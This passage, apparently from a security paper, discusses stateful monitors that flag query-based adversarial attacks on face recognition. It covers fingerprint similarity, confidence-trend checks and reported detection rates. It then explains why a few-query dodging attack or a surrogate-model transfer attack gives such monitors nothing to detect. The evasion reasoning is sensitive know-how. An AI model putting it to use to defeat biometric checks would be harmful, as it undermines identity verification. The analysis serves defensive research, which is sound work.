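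Stateful detection keeps a record of earlier submissions. A typical monitor reduces each image to a fingerprint and raises an alarm when many fingerprints are similar, because a hard-label search can submit tens of thousands of nearly identical images. Harmless submissions, such as successive frames from a security camera, can also be similar, so Lee and colleagues add a second check on how the recognizer's confidence changes over time. Each image in a search depends on the answers to earlier ones, which leaves a pattern in the confidence scores that unrelated frames should not show.

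They tested this on four noise attacks. On mixtures of ordinary and attack queries, their monitor detected every attack sequence and wrongly flagged 6% of harmless ones. The best earlier monitor they cite detected 97% but wrongly flagged 42%. However, Lee and colleagues report ways around such similarity-based monitors, as do Byun and colleagues.

RAF gives a monitor very few queries to examine. On a set of 101 celebrity portraits collected by Kasichainula and colleagues, most of the successful dodging attacks needed only one query. On two larger collections, most needed two. Someone whose phone fails to recognize them may also send several similar pictures in a row. Checking for steadily falling confidence scores is also difficult with so few images, because three unrelated scores fall in order by chance one time in six, and six scores do so one time in 720. A million harmless six-image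 sessions would therefore include about 1,400 such sequences.

The monitor has nothing to compare when an attacker makes the image on a surrogate model and submits only the finished photograph, as anyone would for a passport or a new account. Even a limit of one submission per person would not stop this attack.
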